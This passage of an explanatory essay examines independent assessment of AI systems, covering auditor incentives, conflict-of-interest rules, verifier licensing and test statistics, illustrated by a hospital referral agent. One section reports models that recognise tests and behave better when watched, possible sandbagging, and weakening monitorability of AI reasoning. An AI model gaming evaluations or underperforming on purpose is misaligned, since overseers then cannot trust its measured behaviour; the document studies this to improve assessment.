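If the chance of exposure (r) is 10 per cent and the resulting loss (M) is $1 million, the auditor's expected loss from staying silent is $100,000, which is less than the $400,000 it would lose by reporting honestly. A reformer could raise r by checking the auditor's work, or raise M by punishing bad audits. A reformer could also make next year's business independent of this year's report, so that honesty no longer costs the firm $400,000.

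### An experiment with 473 factories

The Indian state of Gujarat requires certain industrial plants to have an auditor measure their pollution. Under the usual system, each plant chose and paid its auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) compared this system with a reformed one over two years. The trial covered 473 plants in Ahmedabad and Surat, according to 3ie, a non-profit that supported the study. The researchers moved 233 of them to the reformed system and kept the other 240 on the usual one.

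In the reformed system, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random instead of letting the plant choose. The auditor received a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent agencies then repeated a random sample of the measurements to check the auditor's figures. In the second year, auditors could also earn a bonus for accurate reports.

Duflo and colleagues found that the old system was "largely corrupted". Auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit, although the true figures were typically higher. Auditors in the reformed system were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant met a limit, and the plants responded by polluting less. J-PAL, a research network that runs randomised trials of social policies, reports an average cut of 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical gap between one plant's emissions and the average.

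Many audit firms worked for plants in both groups. J-PAL reports that the same auditors were more accurate at the reformed plants than at the others, so differences in skill or character between firms cannot explain the result. A hospital that receives a report from a well-known testing firm should therefore ask about the terms of that job, since the firm's good work elsewhere is weak evidence that this report is accurate.

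The experiment cannot show what would happen if only the source of the money changed, because random assignment, the fixed fee and the repeat measurements all began together, and no group of plants received just one of them. The researchers tried to separate the effects of the bonus and the repeat measurements. They compared audits before and after the bonus began, and compared auditors who had faced different numbers of repeat measurements. J-PAL concludes that the bonus and the repeat measurements each appear to have improved accuracy. These comparisons are less reliable than the main one, because auditors in the second year also had another year of experience with the new system. The design does not separate the effect of random assignment from that of the central pool.

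The Gujarat Pollution Control Board, the state regulator, changed its rules in January 2015 in response to the findings. According to 3ie, auditors would be assigned to plants at random and have their work double-checked. Its account of the new rules does not mention a central pool.

### Can the same reforms work for AI?

The repeat measurements in Gujarat worked because a second team could sample the same plant and compare its figure with the auditor's. The hospital could do something similar. Suppose an assessor reports that the referral agent caught all 600 urgent letters in a test, but has concealed six misses. If other specialists re-read 60 of the letters, chosen at random, they have about a 47 per cent chance of finding at least one of the six. If they re-read 150, the chance is about 82 per cent. Because rheumatologists disagree about borderline cases, one discrepancy would not prove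 that the assessor lied. The hospital would need to look at how often the two sets of specialists differ and in which direction.

Repeating a test of an AI agent is harder than repeating a reading at a factory. *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, an article by Fathom, a non-profit that promotes independent AI assurance, explains that the same input can produce different outputs depending on the model version, the settings or chance. In the article, Shea Brown, who runs the assurance firm BABL AI, says that outside auditors struggle to run repeatable tests on an agent unless the company has built the means to do so. A second assessor would need at least the version that the first one tested, and the contractor would have to preserve it.

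The criteria are a bigger obstacle. Gujarat's auditors measured emissions against a limit that the plant could not change, whereas an AI assessor often works out the criteria with the customer. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, told Fathom that she helps clients define what counts as good "a hundred percent of the time". An assessor could then report truthfully that the referral agent passed an easy test. Repeating the measurement or paying a bonus for accuracy would not expose that, because the figures would be correct. The hospital can close this gap by writing the criteria before the contractor hires an assessor, which would take a few days of its consultants' time.

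Companies also control access, and an evaluator may want a company's permission to enter again next year. Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* quotes the California legislator Rebecca Bauer-Kahan on what evaluators tell her: "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in". A central pool or random assignment would remove that fear only if the company had to admit whichever assessor it was sent.

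Random assignment also needs enough systems and enough competent assessors. It would suit the many contractors who build agents for hospitals and banks better than the handful of companies that train the most capable models, because few assessors have the skills to examine those models and preparing for each new engagement may take months.

### Shopping for a rating

Credit rating agencies grade the chance that a borrower will repay. Before the financial crisis of 2008, banks packaged loans together and paid government-certified agencies to grade the packages. According to Scholl's *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, if an agency's analyst doubted that a package deserved the top grade, the bank could take it to a more compliant agency. An agency that refused to give the top grade would have lost its share of a booming market at once, while any penalty for bad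 grades was perhaps a decade away and never large enough to threaten the firm.

Shopping for an auditor can mislead a buyer even when every auditor is honest. Suppose each auditor has a 20 per cent chance of missing the empty-result defect. A contractor that hires one auditor has a 20 per cent chance of a clean report, but one that hires four, who err independently, has about a 59 per cent chance of getting at least one (1 − 0.8⁴). If the contractor shows the hospital only the clean report, the hospital sees an honest assessment and does not know that three other auditors may have found the defect. A tender should therefore require bidders to list every assessment they have commissioned, including any they stopped early.

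Scholl opposes private AI verifiers and uses the comparison with credit ratings to argue against them. But the rating agencies were predicting losses years ahead, while a hospital that samples its routine queue can discover within weeks whether an assessor overlooked urgent letters. The agencies' incentives resemble those of any assessor whose mistakes take years to surface.

### What changed after Enron

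Enron, an American energy company, collapsed in 2001 after concealing debts and inflating profits. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had also sold it consulting services. Andersen's other clients then abandoned it and the firm broke up, but the threat of ruin had not prevented the bad audits. As with Boeing, a large loss for the firm may matter little to the individuals who make the decision, and a partner whose income depends on one client has more reason to please that client than the firm as a whole does.

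Scholl argues that the threat has since weakened, because governments now avoid destroying large accounting firms for fear of leaving too few. Accountants for FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022, faced a $745,000 fine.

After accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which bans a listed company's auditor from selling that company certain other services, such as bookkeeping, internal audit or the design of its financial information systems. Without this ban, an auditor that designed a client's accounting software would have to judge its own work, and one with a lucrative consulting contract would have more to lose by annoying the client. The Act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects audit firms, but listed companies still pay their auditors.

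AI assessors have no equivalent rules. Fathom notes that many evaluators have commercial relationships with the companies whose systems they might evaluate. If a testing firm found the empty-result defect and then sold the contractor a module to repair it, the firm would be in much the same position as Andersen, because its next test would examine its own repair. The hospital could apply the principle of the 2002 ban by requiring the assessor to declare all its income from the contractor over the past few years and to sell the contractor nothing else until the agent leaves service.

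### When the builder's relative is the tester

US government agencies have had to deal with assessors from the same corporate family as the company that built what they assess. The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Organizational and Consultant Conflicts of Interest* (2026), part of the federal purchasing rules, aims to prevent conflicting roles that might bias a contractor's judgement. A firm that directs the engineering of a system without overall responsibility for building it may not supply the system or any of its major components. A firm that writes the specification for a purchase usually may not compete for the contract that follows. A firm also may not evaluate its own offers, or a competitor's, without proper safeguards. Officials must look for such conflicts early and deal with the serious ones before they award the contract, although an agency head can waive the rules in writing.

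This kind of bias is usually called impaired objectivity, a conflict of interest in which a firm's judgement bears on its own work or revenue. The phrase appears in decisions of the Government Accountability Office (GAO), a congressional body that rules on complaints from losing bidders, but not in the regulation.

GAO's *Solutions71, LLC* (2025) concerned an $18.2 million Air Force order to maintain mapping software, which DDC IT Services won. Its sister company, Diné Source, already had a contract to test code for the same software and recommend improvements. Both belong to a holding company that the Navajo Nation owns, but each has its own management. A losing bidder, Solutions71, objected that Diné Source would be judging its sister company's work.

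The Air Force investigated and found no conflict. Diné Source's testers compared the code with standard parameters, a government test organisation checked it afterwards, and officials made the final decision on whether to accept it. GAO held that officials' final approval does not remove the risk that self-interest has tainted the advice they rely on. It also criticised the Air Force for examining only the code tests and ignoring Diné Source's duty to recommend programme adjustments, which might affect how much work its sister company received.

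GAO ruled that the Air Force's investigation had been cursory and told the agency to do it properly. The Air Force could then remove or reduce the conflict, waive it, or record why there was none. GAO did not find bias, and it rejected two further complaints about inside information. But once GAO has established a potential conflict, it presumes harm, so the losing bidder does not have to prove that anybody gave dishonest advice.

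In another case, the Federal Election Commission gave an accounting contract to a firm that already supplied staff to its purchasing office. The commission said it had kept those staff away from the bids, but it had not documented any analysis of the conflict. Ward & Berry's *Protests Based on Impaired Objectivity Organizational Conflict of Interests* (2026), a law firm's review of such cases, reports that GAO also doubted the remedy. Keeping staff away from information stops them from using it, but their employer still has the same interest in the outcome. By contrast, Inside Government Contracts' *A Tale of Two Impaired Objectivity Investigations* (2025) reports that GAO accepted an agency's arrangements in a case involving Lockheed. The agency had described in detail how it would carry out its own oversight and had changed its purchasing plan in response to the conflict.

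The same reasoning applies to AI firms that both build and assess. Suppose the contractor's sister company offers to test the referral agent on a fixed set of letters, and the hospital's medical director will make the final decision. By GAO's logic, these safeguards would not be enough, because the director would depend on what the sister company reports. Separate management of the two companies would not be enough either. The hospital would need its own people to choose the letters and re-read some of the results. The same question arises, with more at stake, when the company that trained the model also owns the contractor.

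An auditor can also be biased against the product it assesses. A firm that builds triage agents for some hospitals and assesses agents for others may profit if a rival's product fails, so a harsh report from that firm is hard to interpret. Ward & Berry count this conflict of interest as impaired objectivity too.

The federal government is rewriting its conflict-of-interest rules for contractors. In January 2025 the Federal Register's *Preventing Organizational Conflicts of Interest in Federal Acquisition* (2025) proposed defining impaired objectivity in the regulation itself, including conflicts that arise through an affiliate, and requiring bidders to disclose them. It would also have allowed officials to accept the conflict where the risk to performance was low. The government then began a wider overhaul of its purchasing rules. Interim text at the GSA, the agency that runs much federal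 purchasing, kept the existing conflict rules with plain-language edits, and the Department of Commerce (2025) said that later policy would deal with the January proposal. National Law Review's *RFO Round Two* (2026) reports that on 18 September 2026 the rule-making council proposed a new version of the part that contains the conflict rules. Comments closed on 19 October, but according to Wiley's *FAR Council Issues Second Round Of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules* (2026) the council gave no date for a final rule. The rules apply only to federal purchases, so a hospital that wants this protection has to write it into its own contract.

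### Should governments license private verifiers?

Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, has argued that governments should create and supervise a market of AI auditors. Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Jack Clark of the AI company Anthropic set out a similar scheme in 2023. In Scholl's summary, the government decides what outcomes AI systems must achieve and licenses private bodies, called independent verification organisations, to check that they do. Joining is voluntary, but developers that join must obtain a certificate from a licensed body, and they gain partial protection from some kinds of lawsuit. A verifier that fails to secure the required outcomes can lose its licence. Hadfield and Clark would also let verifiers penalise developers, which Fathom's version does not.

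Freedman argues that such bodies could "insulate the facts" from the coercive choices of politics. The government would decide how many missed referrals are tolerable, and verifiers would count them. Competing verifiers would also have a reason to invent better tests.

Scholl replies that independent facts still get drawn into politics, as the evidence that vaccines are safe has been. His main objection is that verifiers competing for developers' business will check only the minimum that the government requires, as quickly and cheaply as they can. In other industries the buyer pushes back, since somebody who buys a building does not want it to burn down. Scholl doubts that buyers of AI will do the same, because neither they nor the developers would bear all the harm if something went wrong. The hospital board that prefers a clean certificate is a small example of a buyer that does not push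 back. Random assignment would stop developers from picking the most lenient verifier, but Scholl thinks it would also destroy the competition that is supposed to improve the tests.

Verifiers could compete on accuracy instead of price and speed. A public body could assign them at random but give more work to those whose results had held up when someone else repeated the tests, much as the Gujarat scheme rewarded accurate auditors. Verifiers would then still have a reason to improve their tests, but not to please the developer.

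The reply works only where errors show up soon. A public body can rank verifiers of referral agents within a year, because it can count the urgent letters each one overlooked. But a careless verifier and a careful one will have the same clean record on a rare catastrophe until it happens, so the body can't rank them on how well they foresee one. Scholl's comparison with the rating agencies is strongest here. Licensed verifiers are therefore more promising for systems that make frequent, countable mistakes than for the worst risks from the most capable models, which worry many advocates of licensing.

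If a certificate protects a contractor from lawsuits and so halves what it stands to lose from a concealed defect, the verifier has to double the chance of discovery to deter concealment as strongly as before. Supporters could answer that joining would do little to weaken deterrence for a contractor with no real prospect of being sued today, and that patients gain a test nobody would otherwise have run. The strength of this answer depends on how large the protection is and how good the tests are, so a legislature that grants the protection should insist on evidence that the tests are good.

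California has begun to build part of such a system. In September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed a law that sets standards for independent verification organisations and another that creates a registry of AI evaluators, Jefferson Public Radio reported. Newsom also appointed a group of experts, due to report in November, to advise on whether to require evaluators to work inside the companies that develop the most powerful systems and whether to set standards for an adequate AI audit. Audit standards matter more to buyers such as the hospital, because buyers can use a registry to find out who evaluates AI, but without a standard for the work they learn little about how well it is done.

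Requiring audits by law may also weaken them. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Jefferson Public Radio that organisations tend to do the minimum when they commission an assessment only to satisfy the law, and that assessors then find it harder to win support for deeper changes. Bauer-Kahan, by contrast, thinks strong legal requirements can prevent testing for show. Both could be right if a law that specifies the quality of the test works better than one that only requires a certificate.

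### Who else could pay?

Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, wants companies and governments to pool money for evaluators so that AI companies no longer pay them directly. According to Jefferson Public Radio, Anthropic has endorsed the idea. A client, an insurer or the state could also pay, but each has its own reasons to want a particular answer.

| Who pays the assessor | Reason to want an accurate report | Reason to want a reassuring one |
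|---|---|---|
| Contractor | Cheaper to repair a defect before anyone gets hurt | A critical report may lose the sale |
| Hospital | Its patients and staff live with the agent | The board has promised a launch date, and a lawyer could quote the report |
| Contractor's insurer | It pays claims when the agent fails | Harm that nobody traces to the agent costs it nothing |
| State | It answers to patients as voters | It may run the hospital and have announced the project |
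| Pool that contractors fund | No single contractor can reward or punish an assessor | Contractors as a group may prefer cheap, quick tests |

An insurer's interest is probably the closest to the patients', but it ends at the policy limit, just as the contractor's ends at its liability cap. Having the hospital pay is the easiest arrangement because it needs no new law. The hospital could sensibly add the assessment to the project budget and choose the assessor itself, although the assessor would then work for a party with an interest in the system. Forty hospitals buying the same agent could share the cost and would be under less pressure from any one board's launch date.

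Changing the payer also does nothing about assessors who hope for a job at the firm they examine. Cooling-off periods address this by barring them from joining that firm for a set time. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, an audit firm cannot audit a client if a member of its audit team took certain senior financial posts there less than a year after working on the audit. Too long a wait would shrink a field that already has few experts. The Solutions71 dispute included a related complaint about an Air Force engineer who left in June 2022, joined the winner's parent company in 2024 and helped write the bid. GAO saw no unfair advantage because the information she might have seen concerned a different kind of work. A one-year wait would probably be enough to stop the referral agent's assessor from negotiating a job with the contractor while writing the report.

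Publishing the terms of an assessment is easier than changing who pays for it. In September 2026, more than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a letter asking the leading AI companies to use evaluators who keep full editorial control and disclose their conflicts of interest. The letter also asked companies to give several evaluation groups the same access as the companies' own safety staff. For a referral agent, a single page could give the fee, who chose the assessor, what the contractor refused to show, and who could have delayed the report. Disclosure lets the hospital discount a report whose terms are poor, though it does not make the assessor honest. If the page must list earlier assessors, the hospital can also see whether the contractor shopped around for a favorable one.

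### Who checks the auditors?

In an established profession, somebody also supervises the auditors. Patrick Sullivan of the compliance firm A-LIGN told Fathom that there will always be a perception of lost impartiality "when it's a pay-for-play business", and that accreditors exist to make sure everyone follows the same rules. Brown would build accreditation first, because clients cannot tell which firms can do the work. An accreditor could repeat a sample of each firm's tests, as the independent agencies did in Gujarat. If assessors pay the accreditor, it has a conflict of interest too, though a milder one, since an accreditor with a hundred applicants would lose little income if one left.

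Accreditation for AI is still narrow. ISO/IEC 42006 gives accreditors criteria only for bodies that certify management systems, so a firm accredited under it may still be unable to find a fault such as an empty laboratory field in a hospital's referral agent. The UK government's roadmap reported in September 2025 that no organisation accredited by UKAS, the national accreditation service, was issuing certificates of competence in AI assurance.

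The UK government considered three ways to raise the quality of assurance. It could accredit firms, certify processes such as a particular kind of bias audit, or certify and register individual professionals. It judged the market too immature for the first two. Best practice is still emerging, so a quality mark for a process might imply a consensus that does not exist, and firms might hesitate to improve a method once it had the mark. Certification can also be slow and expensive. Under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for security products, approval takes six months to a year on average, and an AI agent's model may change in that time.

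The government chose to start with the people who assess AI systems. It planned a consortium of professional and standards bodies that would spend its first year on a voluntary code of ethics, a skills framework and a map of the information assessors need from their customers. Certification or registration of individuals would follow, perhaps beginning with auditors, whose work is relatively mature. The model is the UK Cyber Security Council, which sets professional standards for people who protect computer systems. The government also announced an £11 million fund for new assurance methods, with a first round in spring 2026.

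This order makes sense if the main problem is that assessors lack skills, and the roadmap gives evidence that they do. Firms told the government that they struggled to find staff who understood AI, law and standards together. The roadmap also cites a World Privacy Forum report suggesting that as many as 38 per cent of AI governance tools may use metrics that could cause harm. The Gujarat auditors had a different problem, because the same people reported accurately under one set of terms and inaccurately under another. An assessor following a voluntary code would have to report accurately despite the risk of losing $400,000 in future work, and none of the government's immediate measures would change who chooses or pays that assessor. Until that changes, a hospital that hires a certified professional will know more about the person's competence than about the financial pressure on the report.

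## What can an outside assessor examine, and how much can it show?

Even if the hospital finds an assessor with the right skills and no financial reason to please anyone, the assessor still has to decide what to look at, whom to question and how to turn the answers into a finding. Kim and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University have published a procedure that an outsider can follow from start to finish, and they tried it on two real systems. The accounting firm PwC, which sells assurance, co-sponsors the university centre that helped fund the work.

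### One assessment, step by step

The assessor first identifies who fills each of six roles. For the referral agent, the leader would be the hospital executive who ordered it, and the designer would be the contractor's employee who turned the executive's wishes into a technical task. The developers are the contractor's engineers, the deployers are the hospital IT staff who connect the agent to the hospital's records, and the end-user is the triage nurse. The affected community is the patients and anyone who speaks for them. A responsibility matrix lists these roles against the stages of the system's life, from the decision to use AI, through data, modelling and testing, to deployment and monitoring. The assessor uses it to decide which stages to ask each person about.

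The assessor next interviews people using a separate set of questions for each role, and collects the data, source code, models and project documents. At the hospital, an engineer might explain that the prompt treats a missing laboratory result as unremarkable, and the nurse might mention that the result field has often been blank since the spring. Neither has any reason to think the remark is important, and the assessor may be the first person to hear both. The assessor can then check the source code to confirm what the agent does with a blank field.

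The assessor then grades the system with a maturity matrix, a table that describes poor, better and best practice for each topic. Kim and colleagues use four grades and mark each topic twice, once for the team's process and once for the outcome. For example, one topic is whether a system suits the organisation. The process gets the lowest grade if the team never considered how people do the task today, and the outcome gets it if the current way of working is better than the AI system in every relevant respect. An invented topic for the referral agent shows how the grades work.

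| Grade | Process: how the team dealt with missing results | Outcome: what happens to an urgent letter |
|---|---|---|
| Lagging | Never considered them | It joins the routine queue |
| Basic | Discussed outages but tested none | It sometimes reaches the nurse |
| Intermediate | Tested a broken laboratory link once | It reaches the nurse if the link is down, but not if the result is late |
| Industry-leading | Tests broken, late and misfiled results after every change | It always reaches the nurse, and the IT staff get an alert |

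The marks for process and outcomes can differ, because a careful team may build a poor agent and a careless team may build a good one by luck. Kim and colleagues do not claim to show that a good process causes good outcomes. They give every topic equal weight, so a hospital that worries most about missed emergencies should read the individual marks as well as the overall grade.

The report gives the whole system one of four overall grades. The lowest means the assessor did not get enough access to judge, so a contractor that withholds its defect log cannot pass by default. The second means the assessor had adequate access but the system failed to meet baseline expectations. The third means the system meets the baseline without evidence of best practice, and the fourth means it meets best practice. None of these grades measures a miss rate. The report also recommends improvements, usually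 the practices that would earn the next grade up, and the assessor checks on a later visit whether anyone made them.

### Two trials and six expert opinions

The first trial concerned a tool that a private firm with more than 1,000 employees had built to tag business documents. Kim and colleagues interviewed four employees after the firm had abandoned the tool. Leaders had pushed for it because they were eager to show that the business was doing something with AI, despite little evidence that it was technically feasible. The project team had not adequately consulted the tool's intended users, and its designer described "building something that no one was asking for".

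In the second trial, a public agency of similar size was testing a tool to help allocate housing assistance. Kim and colleagues interviewed seven people, including three end-users. One end-user wanted concrete information about the model's downstream effects but had no way to get it. Three successive teams had worked on the tool, and the same end-user struggled to answer questions about work done long ago. Kim and colleagues conclude that an assessor with limited time may do the most good at the start of a project, when mistakes are easy to correct and the people who made the decisions are still there. For the hospital, that means bringing in the assessor before the contractor writes any code.

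These findings are useful, but they are evidence about the interviews more than about the systems. Kim and colleagues did not collect the data, performance records or documentation that an assessor would need to grade outcomes, so they tried only part of their method. Two members of the research team did the assessing. The maturity matrix drew on interviews from the first trial, so that trial could not test it independently. Both trials looked back at work that teams had already done, and nobody measured whether either organisation improved afterwards. Kim and colleagues call the evidence exploratory and say that a real test of effectiveness would follow organisations for years and compare those that used the method with others chosen at random.

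The researchers consulted six experts from finance, car manufacturing and the non-profit sector, whom they found through professional contacts and referrals. The experts gave their views after a ten-minute presentation. Most thought the method comprehensive, but one found it too general, and another could not "fathom any organization that I worked with" submitting to third-party assurance. Three suggested changes for companies that use somebody else's model, such as adding a role for integrators. The contractor has that role, so the hospital's assessor would have to adapt the matrix to the firm whose work matters most.

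### Why testing the model is not testing the system

The referral agent's language model is its easiest part to test, because an assessor can give it letters and count its errors. But testing the model alone would not detect failures in the link that supplies laboratory results. Suppose the model, given complete information, overlooks 1 urgent letter in 1,000. Suppose also that the link fails for 1 letter in 100, and that a quarter of urgent letters can be recognized as urgent only from a test result. If the agent files those letters as routine whenever the link fails, it misses another 1 urgent letter in 400. In a hospital with 20,000 urgent referrals a year, the model's errors would account for about 20 missed letters and the link failures for about 50.

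Brundage and colleagues describe the general problem that safe components can form an unsafe system. Conversely, good controls around a model with worrying tendencies may keep the risk low.

Davis and colleagues looked for audits that examine how a system's parts fit together, which they call system integration audits. They screened 4,259 documents and kept 58, of which 65.5 per cent proposed or outlined an approach instead of applying an existing one. They found three places where integration can fail and gave a hospital example of each.

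| Where integration can fail | Hospital example from Davis and colleagues | A matching test of the referral agent |
|---|---|---|
| Between components of one system | Sending patient records to a diagnostic model introduces formatting errors that change its output | Delay, blank out and misfile laboratory results, then follow each letter to its queue |
| Between the system and its surroundings | Physicians work an AI system's recommendations into triage | Plant urgent letters among the unflagged ones on a busy day and see whether the nurse finds them |
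| Between two or more AI systems | A commercial language model's summary of a patient's record feeds a separate model that predicts risk | Compare the agent's decisions on full letters with its decisions on letters that another AI tool has summarised |

The third kind of failure is the hardest to examine. Davis and colleagues found that providers and integrators rarely worked together to trace the whole chain, and that only about a quarter of the audits discussed outside vendors' involvement.

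Audits meant to examine a whole AI system often measure only its model. Davis and colleagues cite one that claimed to audit AI systems for classifying skin cancer but reported only model scores, such as the share of cancers the model detected. They also cite a 2025 count in which more than 57 per cent of the measures for responsible AI targeted the model and only 3 per cent targeted the full system. Most of the 58 audits they reviewed had no external, independent auditor, and fewer than 5 per cent referred to an established standard. Their database searches ended in November 2024, before much of the recent growth in AI agents, so the proportions may have changed.

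Some of the collected audits show what good practice might look like. In one, a radiologist and a data scientist spent hours together reading every case the AI had got wrong. In another, researchers studied how seeing an algorithm's risk scores affected the scores social workers gave. An assessor could do both at the hospital by reading each missed letter with a rheumatologist and recording how often the nurse overrules the agent and which of them turns out to be right.

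A poor result is harder to trace to its cause in a system test than in a component test. Anka Reuel, a Stanford doctoral candidate who works on AI evaluation, says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that moving from a model to a system, and then to several agents, adds sources of variation to the result. If the referral agent does worse on Tuesday than on Monday, the cause may be the model, the laboratory link or the nurse's workload. The assessor therefore needs the component tests as well.

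### What a clean test proves

If the assessor has chosen the right thing to test, and the agent flags every one of 300 urgent letters drawn at random from the hospital's post, the assessor can say with 95 per cent confidence that the agent's miss rate is no higher than about 1 per cent. This is the same calculation that gave 600 letters for the 1-in-200 claim.

For other sample sizes, the highest miss rate consistent with n clean tests is about 3 divided by n. The chance that an agent with a miss rate of p gets through n letters without a miss is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e⁻ⁿᵖ when p is small. That chance is about 0.05 when np is 3, since e⁻³ is about 0.05.

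| Clean tests on urgent letters | Highest miss rate still possible (95% confidence) | Missed letters a year among 20,000 urgent referrals |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | About 1 in 100 | 200 |
| 3,000 | About 1 in 1,000 | 20 |
| 30,000 | About 1 in 10,000 | 2 |

The agent in the first row may miss no patients, but 300 clean tests cannot distinguish a perfect agent from one that misses 200 patients a year. Most hospitals could not run the test in the last row, because it needs 30,000 urgent letters, and this hospital takes a year and a half to receive that many. If one letter in ten is urgent, specialists would have to sort through 300,000 letters to find them.

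One miss in 300 letters raises the upper limit from 1 per cent to about 1.6 per cent. To support the original 1 per cent with one miss, the sample would have to be roughly 475 letters. The assessor must fix the sample size beforehand, because someone who keeps adding letters until the result looks good can eventually get a good result from a bad agent. The contractor also can't repair the fault and pass by replaying the same 300 letters, since a clean replay shows only that the repair worked on those.

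Testing can't provide enough evidence about very rare failures, so an assessor also has to rely on the system's design and on arguments about why it is safe. For example, the contractor could write a few lines of ordinary code, outside the language model, that send any letter with a blank result straight to the nurse. An engineer can read that code and try every kind of blank, which gives far better evidence about blank results than testing another thousand letters. The model's misreadings can't be checked this way, because nobody can list them in advance.

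The hospital can also keep collecting evidence once the agent is in use. Checking unflagged letters at random is laborious. If the agent misses 200 urgent letters a year among roughly 180,000 routine ones, a random sample of 1,000 has only about a two-in-three chance of including even one of them. It takes less work to start with patients who turn out to have had an emergency and look up how the agent ranked their original letters. This search will not find patients whose doctors never connected the illness with the delay, so the hospital needs some random checks too.

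### Letters that do not resemble the real ones

The calculation requires the test letters to be independent and typical of the letters the agent will read. If each medical practice uses its own template, and the template determines whether the agent fails, then 300 letters from ten practices provide, in the worst case, only about as much information as ten independent letters.

An overall result can also hide a high miss rate in a small group. If 5 per cent of urgent letters concern patients who speak little English, a sample of 300 urgent letters will include about 15 of theirs. Even if the system misses none of those 15, its true miss rate for the group could still be 18 per cent. To measure that rate more precisely, an assessor has to deliberately collect more of these patients' letters and report the results separately.

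How the assessor presents the letters also matters. In a paper of 13 November 2026, Anthropic argued that single-prompt tests may not reveal how models behave in real situations, and called for tests that follow a conversation as it develops, according to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*. The paper concerned harmful requests, but tests of the referral agent could have a similar limitation. If the agent works through the morning's post in one session, it may handle the fortieth letter differently from the first, and an assessor who tests each letter in a fresh session would not see the difference.

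### When the model suspects a test

Even a sample of typical letters can mislead if the model recognises the test and changes its behaviour. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the forum writer peralice (2026) gave two of Anthropic's Claude models a task with a tempting shortcut and counted how often each cheated by taking it, with and without a line in the prompt saying that the task was part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34 per cent of runs without the line and 7 per cent with it. The rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57 to 53 per cent. The experiment used a single artificial task and took a couple of days, and the writer calls the result very tentative.

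Tests can also make a model look worse than it is. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports a study of models that do a lot of "metagaming", which roughly means reasoning about how someone will score them. To the researchers' surprise, these models respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. The models that scored better in the tests still tended to do better in real use, so a hospital could put some trust in a test's ranking of two contractors' agents even if it distrusted the exact miss rate of each.

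If the agent recognises half of the test letters and takes special care with those, only the other 150 provide evidence about its everyday performance, and the upper limit on its miss rate doubles to 2 per cent. If it recognises nine letters in ten, 30 tests remain and the limit is nearly 10 per cent. If it recognises them all, 300 clean results provide no evidence about its everyday performance.

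How much this matters depends on the kind of failure. A model that doesn't understand an unusual description of vision loss will probably misread it whether or not it suspects a test. How thoroughly a model works is more likely to depend on that suspicion. An agent might look up every patient's earlier results during a test but skip some of those searches in daily use, much as Fable 5.2 took fewer shortcuts after the warning.

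Assessors cannot assume that they will notice when an agent recognises a test. According to Kumari, in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic's 2026 risk report acknowledges that models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers currently believe, and that they could "sandbag", or deliberately perform below their ability during an assessment. Assessors can look for such behaviour by having a second AI model review the agent's actions and the reasoning text it writes while planning them. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, reported on 2 December 2026 that this kind of oversight is getting harder. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) explains that several properties that let monitors catch an AI system are weakening in the models that the institute tests before release. Institute researchers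 Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that some are weakening faster than they expected. Reasoning text with no sign that the agent recognised a test is therefore weak evidence that it took the test for real work.

A better approach is to give the agent as few signs as possible that it is being tested. The hospital could run it in the background for three months on the real post while the consultants go on triaging as before. Nobody would act on the agent's decisions, so patients would face no extra risk, and the contractor would never have seen the letters. The agent would need to use the real laboratory system, because OpenAI found that inconsistencies in simulated tool responses can reveal that a test is artificial even when it replays real work.

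### How much does the assessor take on trust?

Every assessor accepts some things without checking them, and readers of the assessment need to know which. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels for auditing the leading AI developers, and these levels are mainly a way of stating what the assessor accepted unchecked.

| Level | Time and access | What the auditors still take on trust | Estimated cost |
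|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Usually a few weeks; they query the model from outside and see a few internal documents | Most of what the company tells them | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| 2, moderate | Months; they also interview staff, read incident records and repeat some of the company's tests | That the areas they sampled are typical and that the company is not actively deceiving them | $1 million or more |
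| 3, high | Several years; they can examine the inside of every model and any decision | That their monitoring works and that at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several million dollars a year |
| 4, very high | Continuous; several separate teams make unannounced inspections and check the hardware for tampering | That nobody has invented a wholly new way to evade them | Several million dollars a year |

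Brundage and colleagues call the cost estimates very uncertain. In January 2026 they judged that the first level was already achievable and expected the second to be achievable by the middle of the year. They thought the third might be ready in early 2027 and the fourth in late 2027 if significant investment began soon. Much of the technology still missing is meant to provide proof, such as tamper-evident records of how a company has used its computers.

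Assessment at the lowest level can reveal glaring gaps between a company's policies and its documents, but it can't show whether staff do what the documents describe. At the second level, auditors also check that the model they examined is the one the company released. That check matters to the hospital too, because a contractor with forty clients may maintain a dozen versions of its agent and will naturally show the best one.

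The scheme excludes firms that only integrate a model, but the hospital can still require its assessor to state what they accepted without checking. The referral agent's assessor might report that they chose the letters, watched the engineers disconnect the laboratory link, and relied on the contractor's word that no other client had reported missed emergencies. The hospital's medical director could then call two of those clients to check.

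Some assessments of the most capable models are shorter than one would expect even at the lowest level. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models' biological capabilities, agreed on five business days to examine OpenAI's Astra model before its release and got four, NPR reports. Under AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluation organisations have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. SecureBio narrowed its assessment to fit the time it had and published these details. The hospital could likewise ask its assessor to state how long the work took and what had to be left out.

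### When a finding expires

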